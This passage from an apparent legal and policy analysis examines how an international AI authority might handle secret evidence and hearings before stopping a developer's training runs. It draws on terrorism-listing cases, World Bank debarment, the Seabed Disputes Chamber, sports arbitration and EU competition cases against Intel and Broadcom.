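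The test would also need to change. A person can leave a terrorist group, so it makes sense to ask whether the listing is justified now. A developer usually claims that the authority was wrong from the start, and it needs a finding to that effect to get compensation or a corrected counting method. "Reasonable and credible" is a low standard for judging a model's danger, since one worrying test result might satisfy it even if other testers could not reproduce the result.

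## Can a firm or state answer evidence it is not allowed to see?

The UN Ombudsperson may read intelligence that the petitioner never sees, and a developer facing an AI authority could be in the same position as the petitioner. Closed evidence would probably be common in such cases. Hidden training runs leave few public traces, so the authority would often learn of them from intelligence services, which do not want to reveal what their satellites and intercepts can detect. The authority might check a firm's account of its chips against a competitor's records, which are the competitor's trade secrets. Its tests of a model could produce working instructions for a weapon. It might also have learned of a run from an employee who would lose their career, or suffer worse, if the firm found out.

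Different kinds of evidence must be kept from different people. A whistleblower's name must be hidden above all from the accused firm. A competitor's records must not reach the firm's engineers, but the firm's outside lawyers could read them without much harm. Weapon instructions must not reach the public, although the developer has the model and could produce them itself. An authority that treated all evidence alike would withhold far more than it needed to.

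### Special advocates

British courts have dealt with this problem in terrorism cases for more than two decades. After the attacks of September 2001, the government gained the power to detain foreigners whom it suspected of terrorism but could not deport because they risked torture at home. Detainees could appeal to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), a court whose judges saw all the evidence. Detainees and their own lawyers saw only the open evidence. The government's law officers appointed another lawyer, called a special advocate, who also saw the closed evidence and represented the detainee's interests.

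The advocate's tasks, according to a list quoted in an English High Court judgment, include asking for further documents or summaries and probing the evidence. The advocate may take instructions from the client before reading the closed material, but needs the court's permission for any contact after that.

Eleven of the sixteen detainees complained to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgment in *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009) is the leading ruling on how much the government had to tell them. The judges accepted that the government could withhold evidence and that a special advocate could make up for much of the loss. But the advocate needs useful instructions, which a detainee can give only if he knows the allegations. In the court's example, a man accused of attending a training camp at a stated place between stated dates could offer an alibi without learning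 who had reported him. If SIAC had relied solely or decisively on closed evidence, the government had to disclose more than general assertions.

Two of the eleven had already left Britain, so the Court applied this test to nine. Five lost because the government had told them of particular purchases of equipment, or of meetings with named suspects on specific dates. Two won because the open case against them contained little more than an allegation that they belonged to extremist groups. Two others won because, although they knew the government accused them of raising money for terrorists and had seen evidence of the money, they had not seen the evidence connecting it to terrorism. A developer could easily be in a similar position if the authority gave it the full count of its computation, which it might not even dispute, but nothing on why the resulting model was dangerous.

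The ban on contact is the weakest part of the British system. Nine of the thirteen serving special advocates told a parliamentary committee that they could do little in closed hearings without effective instructions from the people they represented. Parliament had supposedly modelled SIAC on a Canadian procedure, but the legal organisation Justice told the Strasbourg court that the Canadian procedure let counsel stay in touch with the appellant even after reading the secret file. The ban would do more damage in an AI case, because an advocate who reads a test log needs an engineer to explain it, and the engineers who know the model best work for the accused. Independent engineers with clearance could partly substitute for them.

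Britain's highest court, then the House of Lords, soon applied the ruling to control orders, which restricted suspects' movements and contacts. Law Gazette's *Closed material* reports that the suspect had to receive enough information to give effective instructions, but not the details or sources of the evidence. Lord Hoffmann agreed only because he felt bound by the Strasbourg court. He thought its decision was wrong and feared it might destroy the control order system. The government later lifted the order on one of the men, known as AF, rather than disclose more.

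Whether a company would get the same minimum is less clear. The Strasbourg judges demanded safeguards close to those of a criminal trial because the detainees faced years in prison without trial. Where liberty was not at stake, British courts have ruled both ways. In 2010 the Court of Appeal required the same disclosure for Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank that the Treasury had shut out of the British financial sector. A year later the Supreme Court refused it to an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance. A firm under a stop order is more like the bank, since an outside authority is stopping its business.

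Bank Mellat's case also shows why someone should check claims that evidence must stay secret. When the case reached the Supreme Court in 2013, the government persuaded the judges to hold the court's first closed session. They concluded afterwards that the secret material made no difference to their reasoning.

### Telling the accused the grounds but not the evidence

EU law sets a minimum standard of disclosure that applies even when no one is detained. ZZ, a French and Algerian citizen, had lived lawfully in Britain for fifteen years when the government excluded him in 2005. It refused him entry again in 2006 on security grounds, and SIAC dismissed his appeal. SIAC conceded in its open judgment that ZZ had learned "little of the case against" him and nothing on "the critical issues". It accepted some of his explanations, such as those about stays in Italy and Belgium, but rejected his denial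 of links to the Armed Islamic Group, an Algerian militant organisation, and gave its reasons only in a closed judgment.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013) distinguishes the grounds of a decision from the evidence for them. A government may withhold evidence, because disclosing it could endanger someone's life or reveal how its agencies work. It must always tell the person the essence of the grounds, because otherwise the right to reply would be useless. According to WLR Daily's *ZZ (France) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (No 2)* (2014), the English Court of Appeal confirmed when the case returned to it that confidentiality could not justify withholding the essence of the grounds.

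The EU judges also refused to presume that claims of secrecy are valid. The government has to prove that disclosure would harm security, and a court that can examine everything decides whether it has. If the court is not convinced, the government can still refuse to disclose, but the court then decides the case without the withheld material, and the government may lose as a result. SIAC's rules are similar. SIAC can order the government to give the appellant a summary, and if the government refuses, SIAC can forbid it to rely on the point.

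Six weeks after *ZZ*, the same court applied these steps to UN sanctions in the second *Kadi* judgment (available on BAILII). It added that when evidence must stay secret, judges may consider having the authority give the accused a summary of it. Either way, they must assess how far the accused's inability to comment weakens the evidence as proof. The General Court has had procedural rules for handling such evidence since 2015.

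The judgment gives no formula for this discount. The discount could sensibly be largest where the accused is likely to have an innocent explanation that nobody else knows. An engineer's message saying "we got past the limit" may refer to a compute threshold or a budget, and only the firm can say which. Heat measurements from a building are less likely to be misunderstood.

Governments can object that disclosing even the essence sometimes reveals the source. If three people know about a training run, telling the firm that the authority knows may expose the informant. Under the rule in *ZZ*, the authority would then have to choose between the informant's safety and the order, while a possibly dangerous run continued. That would be a serious drawback, but the authority can sometimes avoid it by treating the secret as a lead, inspecting the site under a routine programme and basing the order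 on what the inspectors find. This only works if the treaty provides for routine inspections, so that a visit does not itself reveal a tip.

### Ralls and the unclassified file

American law requires less. In March 2012 the Ralls Corporation, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four companies that planned wind farms in Oregon, near a US naval installation. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of senior officials who review foreign takeovers, issued temporary orders that stopped construction and restricted Ralls' access to the sites. In September President Obama prohibited the purchase and ordered Ralls to sell. Ralls sued because neither CFIUS nor the President had let it see and rebut their evidence.

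In *Ralls v CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the government had to notify the company Ralls of the official action, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply, according to the law-firm alert *Landmark CFIUS Ruling in Ralls Case* (2014). Ralls had already met CFIUS and submitted its own evidence, but the court considered this insufficient, according to vLex's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*. By that standard, Anthropic's talks with Commerce officials in June 2026 would not have been a fair hearing unless the officials showed the company their unclassified evidence.

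The lower court then ordered CFIUS to give Ralls its unclassified information and factual findings, accept a written rebuttal and send the President an updated recommendation (*Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*). The parties settled in 2015.

Even after its victory, Ralls could not contest the President's finding that its purchase threatened national security. Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Decision in Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS May Provide a Peek* notes that executive privilege might protect even unclassified documents. JD Supra's *Shedding Light on CFIUS* says much of the evidence in puzzling cases may be classified, so companies may learn little. Officials decide what to classify, and the court did not require a summary of the classified part. A company whose whole file was classified might therefore receive little more than notice, whereas *ZZ* would entitle a person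 to the essence of the case.

Many foreign developers would not get even this much. Ralls owned property in Oregon, but Allen's *Due Process Boundaries of U.S. Economic Sanctions* explains that foreign parties without a sufficient connection to the United States cannot rely on constitutional due process.

### Cleared lawyers and independent reviewers

Another solution is to let the accused's own lawyer read the file under a confidentiality order. In cases brought by Guantánamo detainees, American judges let security-cleared lawyers read classified evidence on condition that they did not reveal it to their clients. The US Commerce Department similarly lets a foreign exporter's lawyers read American rivals' confidential figures in anti-dumping cases, which concern imports sold at unfairly low prices.

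Unlike a special advocate, a cleared lawyer is chosen by the accused and can keep talking to them throughout the case. The lawyer can, for example, ask the client's engineers how a training run normally looks without saying why. But an intelligence service has to trust that the lawyer's questions will not give the secret away. Clearance also takes time, and a government may refuse it to a lawyer for a foreign firm. Cleared lawyers would best suit disputes over a competitor's data, because the competitor mainly fears the firm's engineers seeing the data, and breaking the confidentiality order could end a lawyer's career.

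An independent reviewer like the Ombudsperson gives the accused less help than a cleared lawyer would, because nobody on the accused's own side reads the closed evidence. An AI authority could use both, with a reviewer inspecting the intelligence and cleared lawyers handling the commercial records.

### Iran and the "alleged studies"

The problem has also arisen for states, with no court to set a minimum for disclosure. From 2005 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) received intelligence, at first from the United States, suggesting that Iran had studied uranium conversion, high explosives and a missile warhead that could carry a nuclear device. The agency called this work the "alleged studies". In August 2007 it agreed to give Iran access to the documents it held, and Iran agreed to assess them.

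Much of the material had reached the agency only in electronic form, and the governments that supplied it did not allow the agency to give Iran copies. Iranian officials saw some of it during meetings. In May 2008 Iran replied with a 117-page assessment that called the documents forged but confirmed some names of people, places and organisations. The agency complained that the reply dealt mainly with form and format.

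Iran complained that it could not refute documents it had not received. The governments that supplied them wanted to protect their sources. Mohamed ElBaradei, director-general of the International Atomic Energy Agency, repeatedly urged those governments to let him share more.

Iran had a good point about authenticity, because someone who sees a document only on a screen cannot examine the original file or check when it was created, and can challenge little except surface defects. Its complaint was weaker on substance, because it did not need copies to explain what the people and organisations it had confirmed were working on. The allegations would probably have been specific enough to answer under the Strasbourg test. The agency's best response was to look for corroboration, and by 2011 it could cite information from more than ten member states as well as its own inquiries.

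A treaty on AI could require any state that supplies intelligence against another member to approve a version the accused may see. Until the state did so, the authority could use the material only to decide where to inspect.

### An image, an informant and a model test

Suppose the authority believes that a firm trained a model above the compute threshold in an undeclared building, and that the model can help someone make a dangerous virus. Its evidence is a satellite image, an account from an informant at the firm, and an evaluation of the model. The firm has since released the model to customers.

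| Evidence | Disclose | Summarise | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite image | The location, the date and a commercial image of the same site | What the sharper image adds, such as new power lines and cooling units | The sharper image and the satellite's capabilities |
| Informant | The building, the months and the rough number of chips | Whether the informant saw the run or only heard of it | The name, the job and any detail that only a few employees knew |
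| Model evaluation | The model version, test date, scoring method and overall result, and whether safeguards were on | The kinds of question and an edited example of a failure | The exact questions and the dangerous parts of the answers |

A secret image of a firm's building could be strong evidence that the building has the power and cooling of a large data centre, but it can't show what the chips computed. The firm loses little by not seeing the image, because it can respond by opening the building and showing its logs.

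The informant's account should not support a final order by itself. Under the Strasbourg court's rule for criminal trials, a conviction must not depend solely or decisively on anonymous statements, even when defence counsel has been able to question the witness. A stop order is not a conviction, so the account could justify an inspection or a halt of a few days. Before the authority relies on it for longer, a special advocate or reviewer should question the informant, particularly about any grudge or any job offer from a competitor. If disclosing the building, the months and the number of chips would identify the informant, the authority should use the account only as a lead.

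Model evaluations are the hardest evidence to justify keeping from a developer, since the firm can get the same answers from its own model. The remaining risks are that the material leaks or that the developer trains the model to pass the questions. The authority could show the full results to a few of the firm's engineers in a secure room and use new questions for any retest. Testing mistakes tend to be in the details, such as a grader accepting a recipe that would not work. Any questions and answers the authority still withholds should therefore count for very little unless a second laboratory has independently reached a similar result.

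The reviewer would also have to find out whether the pieces of evidence are independent. If the intelligence service's estimate of the number of chips came from the same informant, the authority would be counting one person's claim twice, and the firm would have no way of knowing.

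## Which international bodies sanction firms directly, and what hearing do they give?

Before a court can examine the authority's evidence, the developer has to get the authority into court, and international organisations are usually immune from suit. The reason is that they belong to all their members, and no single government should be able to use its own judges to interfere with them. A developer could still sue the implementing state over that state's measure, as Kadi sued the EU. To challenge the authority itself, it would need a remedy that the founders had built in. The World Bank, the International Seabed Authority and the anti-doping system in sport all offer private parties a remedy of this kind. (The European Commission also fines firms directly, but it answers to the EU's own courts.)

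### How far immunity reaches

British programmers Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy worked for years at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt, on contracts with outside firms. When the contracts ended in 1990, they claimed that German law on temporary staff had made them the agency's employees. The agency invoked its immunity, and the German labour courts dismissed the claim. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights accepted immunity as a legitimate way to protect organisations from interference, but said a "material factor" was whether the two men had another reasonable way to protect their rights. The court found that they did, because they could have gone to the agency's independent Appeals Board or sued the firms that had hired them out, and it unanimously found no violation.

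On this reasoning, an AI authority that offered no appeal might lose its immunity in European courts. But the judges treated the alternative remedy as a factor, not a requirement. In 2013 the same court let Dutch judges dismiss a suit against the UN by relatives of men murdered at Srebrenica, even though the relatives had no other forum for their claim. That case concerned peacekeepers sent by the Security Council. An authority founded on an ordinary treaty would have a weaker claim to the same treatment, but a developer suing it still couldn't count on winning.

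American law allows lawsuits against some international organisations over commercial activities with a sufficient connection to the United States. Farmers and fishermen in Gujarat, India, sued the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private business, saying that a coal-fired power plant built with its $450 million loan had polluted their land and water. In *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court held, by seven votes to one, that a 1945 statute gives international organisations only the immunity that foreign governments have today, which does not cover such commercial activities. But the statute is only a default, and an organisation's charter can give it full immunity, as the treaties on the UN and the International Monetary Fund do.

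The villagers still lost, because the D.C. Circuit's *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2021) found that the core of their complaint was conduct in India, even though the Corporation had made its decisions in Washington. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time in April 2022, according to SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*.

A stop order would fit the commercial exception even less well than a loan does, because private companies lend money but don't order each other to shut down data centres. *Jam* would therefore help those who do business with the authority, such as its landlord, more than the developers it regulates.

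### The World Bank: suspended first, heard afterwards

The World Bank bars firms from the projects it finances if they commit fraud, corruption, collusion, coercion or obstruction. A construction company that invents past projects to win a road contract, for example, commits fraud. The Bank needs no state to carry out the ban because it is withholding its own money.

The World Bank's investigators, the Integrity Vice Presidency, send their file, including any evidence in the company's favour, to the Suspension and Debarment Officer, a separate Bank official. Under the Bank's *Sanctions Proceedings and Settlements in Bank Financed Projects* (2023), the officer decides whether the evidence supports a reasonable belief that the company "more likely than not" did what the investigators allege. If so, the officer sends the company a notice with the accusations, the evidence and a recommended penalty.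 In the financial year to June 2025, the officer reviewed 20 cases, issued 13 notices and sent several files back because the evidence was insufficient, according to Mayer Brown's *The World Bank Group* (2026).

The investigators can ask the officer to withhold evidence, for example if disclosing it might endanger someone. They must show that the company could still give a "meaningful response". If the officer refuses, the investigators may withdraw the evidence or the case. This is close to the rule in *ZZ*. But the company never sees the request, so it can't dispute the need for secrecy.

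The company usually loses its eligibility as soon as the notice goes out. The National Law Review reported in 2014 that this happened whenever the officer recommended more than six months' debarment. Investigators can also ask for a suspension before they finish a case, if they expect to complete it within a year and the officer would recommend at least two years' debarment. An early suspension lasts six months, and the officer can extend it by up to six more. The company may object within 30 days, but the officer lifts the suspension only for a manifest error or an equally clear reason.

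After the notice, the company can send the officer a short written explanation. The World Bank's *Sanctions System Data Companion* (2025) counts 195 explanations since the present system began in the 2007 financial year, while 446 accused parties sent none. Of the 195 cases with an explanation, the officer left the recommended penalty unchanged in 151, reduced it in 40 and dropped only four.

A company that does not appeal within 90 days receives the recommended penalty. If it appeals, the World Bank Group Sanctions Board takes the case. The Board's members come from outside the Bank, although the Bank Group appoints them. The Board's *Sanctions Board Insights* (2026) mentions that one member, Nassib Ziadé, also presides over the International Monetary Fund's administrative tribunal and the UN's appeals tribunal for staff. The Board decides the case afresh, without deferring to the officer's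 view, on the same "more likely than not" standard. Either side can ask for a hearing. Over the past ten years, decisions have taken an average of about ten months from the appeal, or eleven with a hearing.

The mildest penalty is a reprimand. Under conditional non-debarment, a firm stays eligible as long as it meets set conditions, such as improving its anti-corruption controls. Debarment can last for a fixed term, or for a minimum term after which the firm must show that it has reformed. Debarments from the Bank's own cases in 2025 ranged from fifteen months to five years and five months. The Bank can also demand restitution, and a consulting firm in India agreed that year to pay $200,000. If the Bank refuses to release a firm at the end of the minimum term, the firm can complain to the Board that the refusal was arbitrary, but this review is much narrower than the review of the original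 accusation.

Under a 2010 agreement, the World Bank Group and the Asian, African, European (the EBRD) and Inter-American development banks also enforce each other's longer debarments. In the year to June 2025, the World Bank adopted 20 from the other banks, including eleven-year bans that the Inter-American bank had imposed on an Ecuadorian telecoms company, Telconet, and its affiliates. The other banks don't hold a new hearing, so a firm has to win its case at the first bank.

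### Why do so few firms appeal?

The Bank has sanctioned 850 parties since the 2007 financial year. Half (425) didn't contest the officer's recommendation, 263 settled, and the Sanctions Board set the penalties for only 162. In the latest year, 12 of the 15 parties whose time to appeal ran out had not appealed. But the Board cleared all three parties whose cases it decided that year (two firms and one individual). Mayer Brown reports that in recent years the Board has often imposed shorter debarments than the officer recommended.

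Most firms that don't appeal may be guilty, since investigators choose which cases to bring and forged documents are easy to prove. But the timetable also discourages innocent firms from appealing. Two of the companies that didn't appeal received minimum terms of 18 months. An appeal would have taken most of that time while they remained suspended, although the Board can take time already served into account. Three cleared parties are too few to show how many of the firms that didn't appeal would have won. An AI developer would be under more pressure to accept a sanction, since the first ten months of a halt may harm it more than the rest.

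### The Seabed Disputes Chamber

The International Seabed Authority, created by the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. It has about thirty exploration contracts with governments, state enterprises and private companies. A private company needs a member state to sponsor it. Article 178 makes the Authority immune from legal process, but the same treaty provides a court, the Seabed Disputes Chamber, made up of eleven judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg.

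Article 187 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a contractor sue the International Seabed Authority in the Seabed Disputes Chamber over their contract, or over acts that directly affect the contractor's legitimate interests. A sponsored applicant can also sue if the Authority refuses it a contract, and a firm can claim damages for the Authority's wrongful acts. Either side can take a dispute that only concerns the contract's meaning to commercial arbitration. The sponsoring state receives notice of its company's case and may submit statements, but the company runs the case. Member states must enforce the Chamber's decisions like judgments of their own highest courts.

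Article 189 bars the Chamber from replacing the Authority's discretion with its own or striking down the Authority's regulations. The Chamber can decide whether the Authority broke the contract or the Convention in a particular case, exceeded its jurisdiction or misused its power. A mining company could therefore argue that the Authority had applied a pollution limit wrongly, but not that the limit was too strict. An AI developer before a similar chamber could dispute how its computation was counted toward the compute threshold, but not the threshold itself. Whether it could dispute a finding that its model was dangerous would depend on whether the judges treated that as a question of fact or of discretion.

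Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the International Seabed Authority may suspend or terminate a contract for serious, persistent and wilful violations despite warnings, or for defying a final ruling. The Convention gives contractors unusual protection, because the Authority can't carry out such a decision, or collect a fine, until the contractor has had a reasonable opportunity to go to court. Only emergency orders to prevent serious harm to the marine environment take effect at once. An AI treaty could copy these rules almost word for word, but its emergency exception might cover most of the important orders.

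By the end of 2025 the Chamber had not decided any dispute involving a contractor, so no one knows how well the system works under pressure. Its only proceeding was a 2011 advisory opinion, requested by the Authority's Council, on what sponsoring states must do. This is probably because commercial mining under the Authority has not begun, so contractors have had little to lose. Contractors can also seek mining rights from a government outside the treaty. In April 2025 a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose other subsidiaries hold contracts with the Authority, applied to the United States, which never joined the Convention, for mining rights. A country with many AI chips that stayed outside an AI treaty could likewise offer developers permission to operate there.

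### The Court of Arbitration for Sport

An athlete who fails a doping test often faces a provisional suspension before any hearing. The first decision usually comes from a national or federation panel, and the athlete can then appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, a private tribunal in Lausanne. Each side normally chooses one arbitrator from the court's list, and a third presides. The arbitrators have full power to review the facts and the law, so they can hear new experts and replace the decision with their own. During the Olympic Games, a special division of the court aims to rule within 24 hours.

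The court has also heard a dispute that looks more like one between an AI authority and a national regulator. In 2019 the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) found that someone in Moscow had deleted and altered laboratory data that Russia had to hand over. WADA's executive committee declared the Russian Anti-Doping Agency noncompliant and proposed four years of sanctions that would keep Russia's flag out of major events and bar the country from hosting them. When the Russian agency disputed this, rules in force since 2018 required WADA to bring the case to the court and prove it, and nothing took effect in the meantime.

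WADA filed its case in January 2020 and the court ruled on 17 December. The three arbitrators agreed that the Russian agency had broken the rules but cut the sanctions from four years to two. They also softened the terms, for instance by letting uniforms carry the word "Russia" beside "neutral athlete". Their reasons included proportionality and the wish to encourage a new generation of Russian athletes to compete cleanly. WADA said it was disappointed with the penalty. The sanctions might have come too late for the Tokyo Olympics if the pandemic had not postponed the Games from July 2020 to 2021.

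Critics of the Court of Arbitration for Sport object that athletes don't freely choose it and that the athletes' opponents have too much influence over it. Athletes have to accept its jurisdiction in order to compete. The council that runs the court and approves its list of arbitrators draws most of its members from the Olympic movement and sports federations, which are often the athlete's opponents. Claudia Pechstein, a German speed skater banned for two years, took both complaints to the European Court of Human Rights. In 2018 the judges agreed that she had not consented freely, since the alternative was to give up her profession, and concluded that the sports court therefore had to meet the standards of Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. They found by five votes to two that it was independent enough, but held that it should have given her a public hearing.

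European courts have since called for closer judicial review of arbitration awards. Swiss courts can set an award aside only on narrow grounds. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that they had not examined the runner Caster Semenya's challenge to testosterone limits rigorously enough. Weeks later the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about a Belgian football club, that courts in the EU must be able to check such awards against the fundamental rules of EU law.

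### The three systems compared

| | World Bank | Seabed Authority | Anti-doping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A Bank official, then a board of outsiders that the Bank appoints | The Authority's Council, then judges whom states elect | Sports bodies, then arbitrators; WADA has to go to arbitration if a national agency disputes its finding |
| When the sanction begins | Usually with the notice, as a suspension | After a chance to go to court, except in emergencies | For an athlete, often before the hearing; for a national agency, after the award |
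| Review | Full | Legality and contract; no review of discretion or regulations | Full, then narrow review by Swiss courts |
| Time | Ten to eleven months from appeal to decision | No contractor's case decided | Eleven months in the Russian case; about a day at the Olympics |

Judges elected by states are the most independent of the prosecutor, though a developer may worry that they are close to governments. The World Bank's Sanctions Board gives the most thorough second review of the facts. The Bank's suspensions are tolerable because a suspended builder can still work for everyone except the development banks, whereas a developer under a stop order can't train its model anywhere the treaty applies.

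### A developer that never signed anything

All of these systems rely in some way on consent. Companies accept the Bank's rules when they bid, mining firms sign contracts, and athletes sign entry forms or join federations. An AI authority could get similar consent by making it a condition of buying advanced chips or of permission for a large training run. But after the *Pechstein* ruling, European courts would probably regard this consent as compulsory and expect the authority's tribunal to provide the safeguards of a court. Consent would also not cover the developers most likely to receive a stop order, those that trained in secret or believed they were below the threshold.

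The seabed system is the best starting point for giving a hearing to a developer with no contract, because the Chamber's power comes from a treaty. States can agree by treaty to let someone who has signed nothing bring a case, although Article 187 doesn't go that far. Drafters would need to extend standing to any person named in an order and drop the requirement of a sponsoring state, which would leave a developer dependent on its government. They should also replace the Chamber's limited review with a fresh review of the facts, like the Bank's.

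The Olympic division's speed would be harder for an AI authority to copy. The division can rule in a day because its arbitrators are already on site and the question is usually narrow, such as whether an athlete may compete the next day. Few of the authority's disputes would be as narrow, apart from those over a computation count.

An appeal open to every developer would also help the authority, because under *Waite and Kennedy* it would be the authority's best argument for keeping its immunity in European courts. Without that immunity, the authority would have to defend its orders before national judges in dozens of countries.

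## How does the European Commission hear companies before it fines or restricts them?

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can punish a company that has not signed a contract or entry form with it. It has enforced Europe's bans on cartels and on the abuse of market power since the 1960s, and many of the companies it fines are American or Asian. Its hearing procedure is more developed than that of any other supranational body that sanctions firms. In August 2026 it gained enforcement powers over developers of general-purpose AI models, under rules that give those developers fewer rights than companies have in competition cases.

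### From the inspection to the decision

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2009) is the basis of the competition procedure. If the Commission suspects that a chipmaker pays its customers to avoid a rival's products, its officials may arrive at the chipmaker's offices without warning, copy files and seal rooms. If the company refuses to let them in, they need help from the national police, and in many countries a judge's permission. The judge can check that the inspection order is genuine and that force would be neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot question whether the inspection is necessary. Only the EU courts can decide that, usually after the officials have left.

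If the evidence looks strong enough, the Commission sends the company a statement of objections, which works like a charge sheet. The EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court (Second Chamber)* (2025) explains that, in its final decision, the Commission may not accuse the company of any other infringement or rely on facts the company had no chance to answer. This rule is valuable because notice does little to protect a company if the authority can change its case after hearing the reply.

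The company can then see the Commission's file, except for internal papers and other firms' business secrets. The file includes documents that help the company's defence. The company has at least four weeks to reply in writing and can ask for an oral hearing, which is closed to the public. A Hearing Officer independent of the investigating team runs the hearing. Under the procedural rules of the European Commission (2015), the officer can let the company, complainants, national authorities and Commission staff question one another. The officer also settles disputes over deadlines and access to documents, and reports to the commissioners on whether the company could exercise its rights.

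Commission staff draft the decision, a committee of national competition authorities gives an opinion, and the commissioners vote. A fine can reach 10 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover. The company can appeal to the General Court, which may annul the decision and may also cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A further appeal to the Court of Justice covers only points of law.

### Investigator, prosecutor and judge

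The standard objection is that the Commission does three jobs that should be separate. The same department collects the evidence, writes the charges and drafts the verdict, and officials who have spent years on a case may miss its weaknesses. The commissioners who vote are politicians and usually have not attended the hearing. The Hearing Officer can make the department hand over a document but cannot acquit the company. When the US Justice Department brings an antitrust case, by contrast, it has to persuade a judge before the company pays anything.

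In *Menarini v. Italy* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights gave the best-known answer to this objection. Italy's competition authority had fined the drug company Menarini €6 million for fixing prices and sharing the market for diabetes tests. The judges held that a fine of this size was criminal in nature, so the company was entitled to a fair trial. They also held that an administrative body may impose such a fine if a court with "full jurisdiction" can later overturn it on the facts as well as the law. By six votes to one, they found that the Italian courts had met this standard.

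The EU has not joined the European Convention, so nobody can bring the same complaint directly against the Commission. But the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives equivalent protection, and the Court of Justice has relied on *Menarini* to defend the Commission's system.

EU judges may not review cases as fully as that answer assumes. They can replace the Commission's decision only on the size of the fine. They can check the facts behind a finding that a company broke the law, and they can annul the finding, but they cannot rewrite it. They generally examine only the arguments that the company raises. On complicated economic questions they traditionally looked only for obvious errors, although the Court of Justice held in 2011 that the Commission's discretion does not excuse judges from a thorough review. The dissenting judge in *Menarini* complained similarly that the Italian courts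 had left the technical judgments to the competition authority.

Courts tend to defer on technical judgments, such as a finding that an AI model is dangerous. A court might also not treat a stop order as a criminal penalty, because the order is meant to prevent harm. The developer might then have to rely on the weaker guarantees for civil disputes.

### Intel's fine

The case against the chipmaker Intel shows how much the depth of review matters. The Commission received complaints in 2000 and found in 2009 that Intel had tried to exclude its rival AMD in eight ways. Five were rebates for customers that bought mostly from Intel. The other three, which lawyers call "naked restrictions", were payments to HP, Acer and Lenovo to cancel, delay or limit sales of computers with AMD chips.

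| Date | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2009 | Commission | Fine of €1.06 billion |
| June 2014 | General Court | Intel's challenge fails entirely |
| September 2017 | Court of Justice | Sends the case back to the General Court |
| January 2022 | General Court | Annuls the findings on rebates and the whole fine |
| September 2023 | Commission | New fine of €376,358,000 for the three payments |
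| October 2024 | Court of Justice | Rejects the Commission's appeal over the rebates |
| December 2025 | General Court | Cuts the new fine to €237,105,540 |

In 2014 the General Court considered the rebates harmful by their nature, so it saw no need to examine Intel's criticisms of the Commission's economic test, which asked whether a rival as efficient as Intel could have matched the rebates without selling at a loss. The Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the General Court had to address those criticisms because the Commission had relied on the test. TRT World's *Intel wins court appeal against EU's $1.2B antitrust fine* reported that the General Court then found the Commission's analysis "incomplete". It reached the opposite result from 2014 mainly because it examined the same decision more closely.

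Defenders of the system can point out that an EU court eventually found the mistakes. Critics can reply that Intel waited nearly thirteen years after the fine for that ruling, and that it lost its first court challenge because the judges had not checked for them.

The 2017 judgment also dealt with the Commission's failure to properly record an interview with an executive of Dell, one of Intel's customers. The Court of Justice held that officials should have recorded it, but did not annul the decision on this ground because Intel had not shown that a proper record would have helped its defence, which is hard to show when no such record exists.

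After the 2022 judgment, the Commission had to repay the fine, potentially with interest, according to Slaughter and May's *General Court annuls European Commission's 2009 €1.06 billion fine on Intel*. It could still fine Intel for the three payments, which Intel could no longer contest. On 2 May 2023 it wrote to Intel to explain, step by step, how it would calculate a new fine, and gave the company eight weeks in all to reply. From the letter, Intel correctly estimated that the fine would be about €376 million. The Commission did not issue a new statement of objections or hold an oral hearing, and the General Court held that neither was required because the accusation was not new.

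Intel argued that the payments affected only 8.2 per cent of the computers in the original case, while the new fine was 35.5 per cent of the old one. The General Court reduced the fine by 37 per cent, although it found that the Commission had calculated it lawfully. The judges gave more weight to the modest number of computers and to a gap of 12 months between some of the restrictions. If the court had reviewed only legality, the fine would have stayed at €376 million, because the Commission had broken no rule.

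Intel also wanted a discount for the length of the proceedings and the damage to its reputation. The judges refused because a company harmed by excessive delay must sue the EU separately for damages. Crofts (2026), in *Intel antitrust saga to continue as company appeals again*, reported that Intel had appealed once more and that the Commission had accepted the reduced fine. The EU published the appeal in April 2026, according to MLex's *Intel's EU court appeal against reduced €237m fine is published* (2026), and it still appears to be pending.

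Some large fines survive appeal. In July 2026, eight years after the Commission's decision, the Court of Justice upheld the penalty against Google over its Android system (Avcıoğlu 2026, *Google loses EU court fight over $4.7B Android antitrust fine*). The General Court had earlier reduced the fine from €4.34 billion to €4.125 billion, a cut of about 5 per cent.

### Broadcom and the fast route

The Commission can also order interim measures before it finishes a case. Under Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003, it can do so if it finds on first examination that a company has broken the law, and if there is an urgent risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. The Commission first used this power in 2019, against the American chipmaker Broadcom.

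On 26 June 2019 the Commission opened an investigation into Broadcom's contracts with makers of television set-top boxes and modems, and sent Broadcom a statement of objections about interim measures the same day. On 16 October it ordered Broadcom to stop applying certain exclusivity terms in its agreements with six customers. The order was to last up to three years. Broadcom appealed, but in October 2020 it settled the investigation by promising to change its contracts, so the EU courts never ruled on the order.

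Broadcom received the accusations in writing and could answer them, all in less than four months. That is much faster than in Intel's case, but still too slow for a company whose training run has been halted. The order also restricted Broadcom far less than a halt would, since it could keep selling chips while it argued. Interim measures work well when a company can comply by changing one contract clause, but the Commission has not had to show that they work when they cover a whole product.

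### What the AI Act gives a developer

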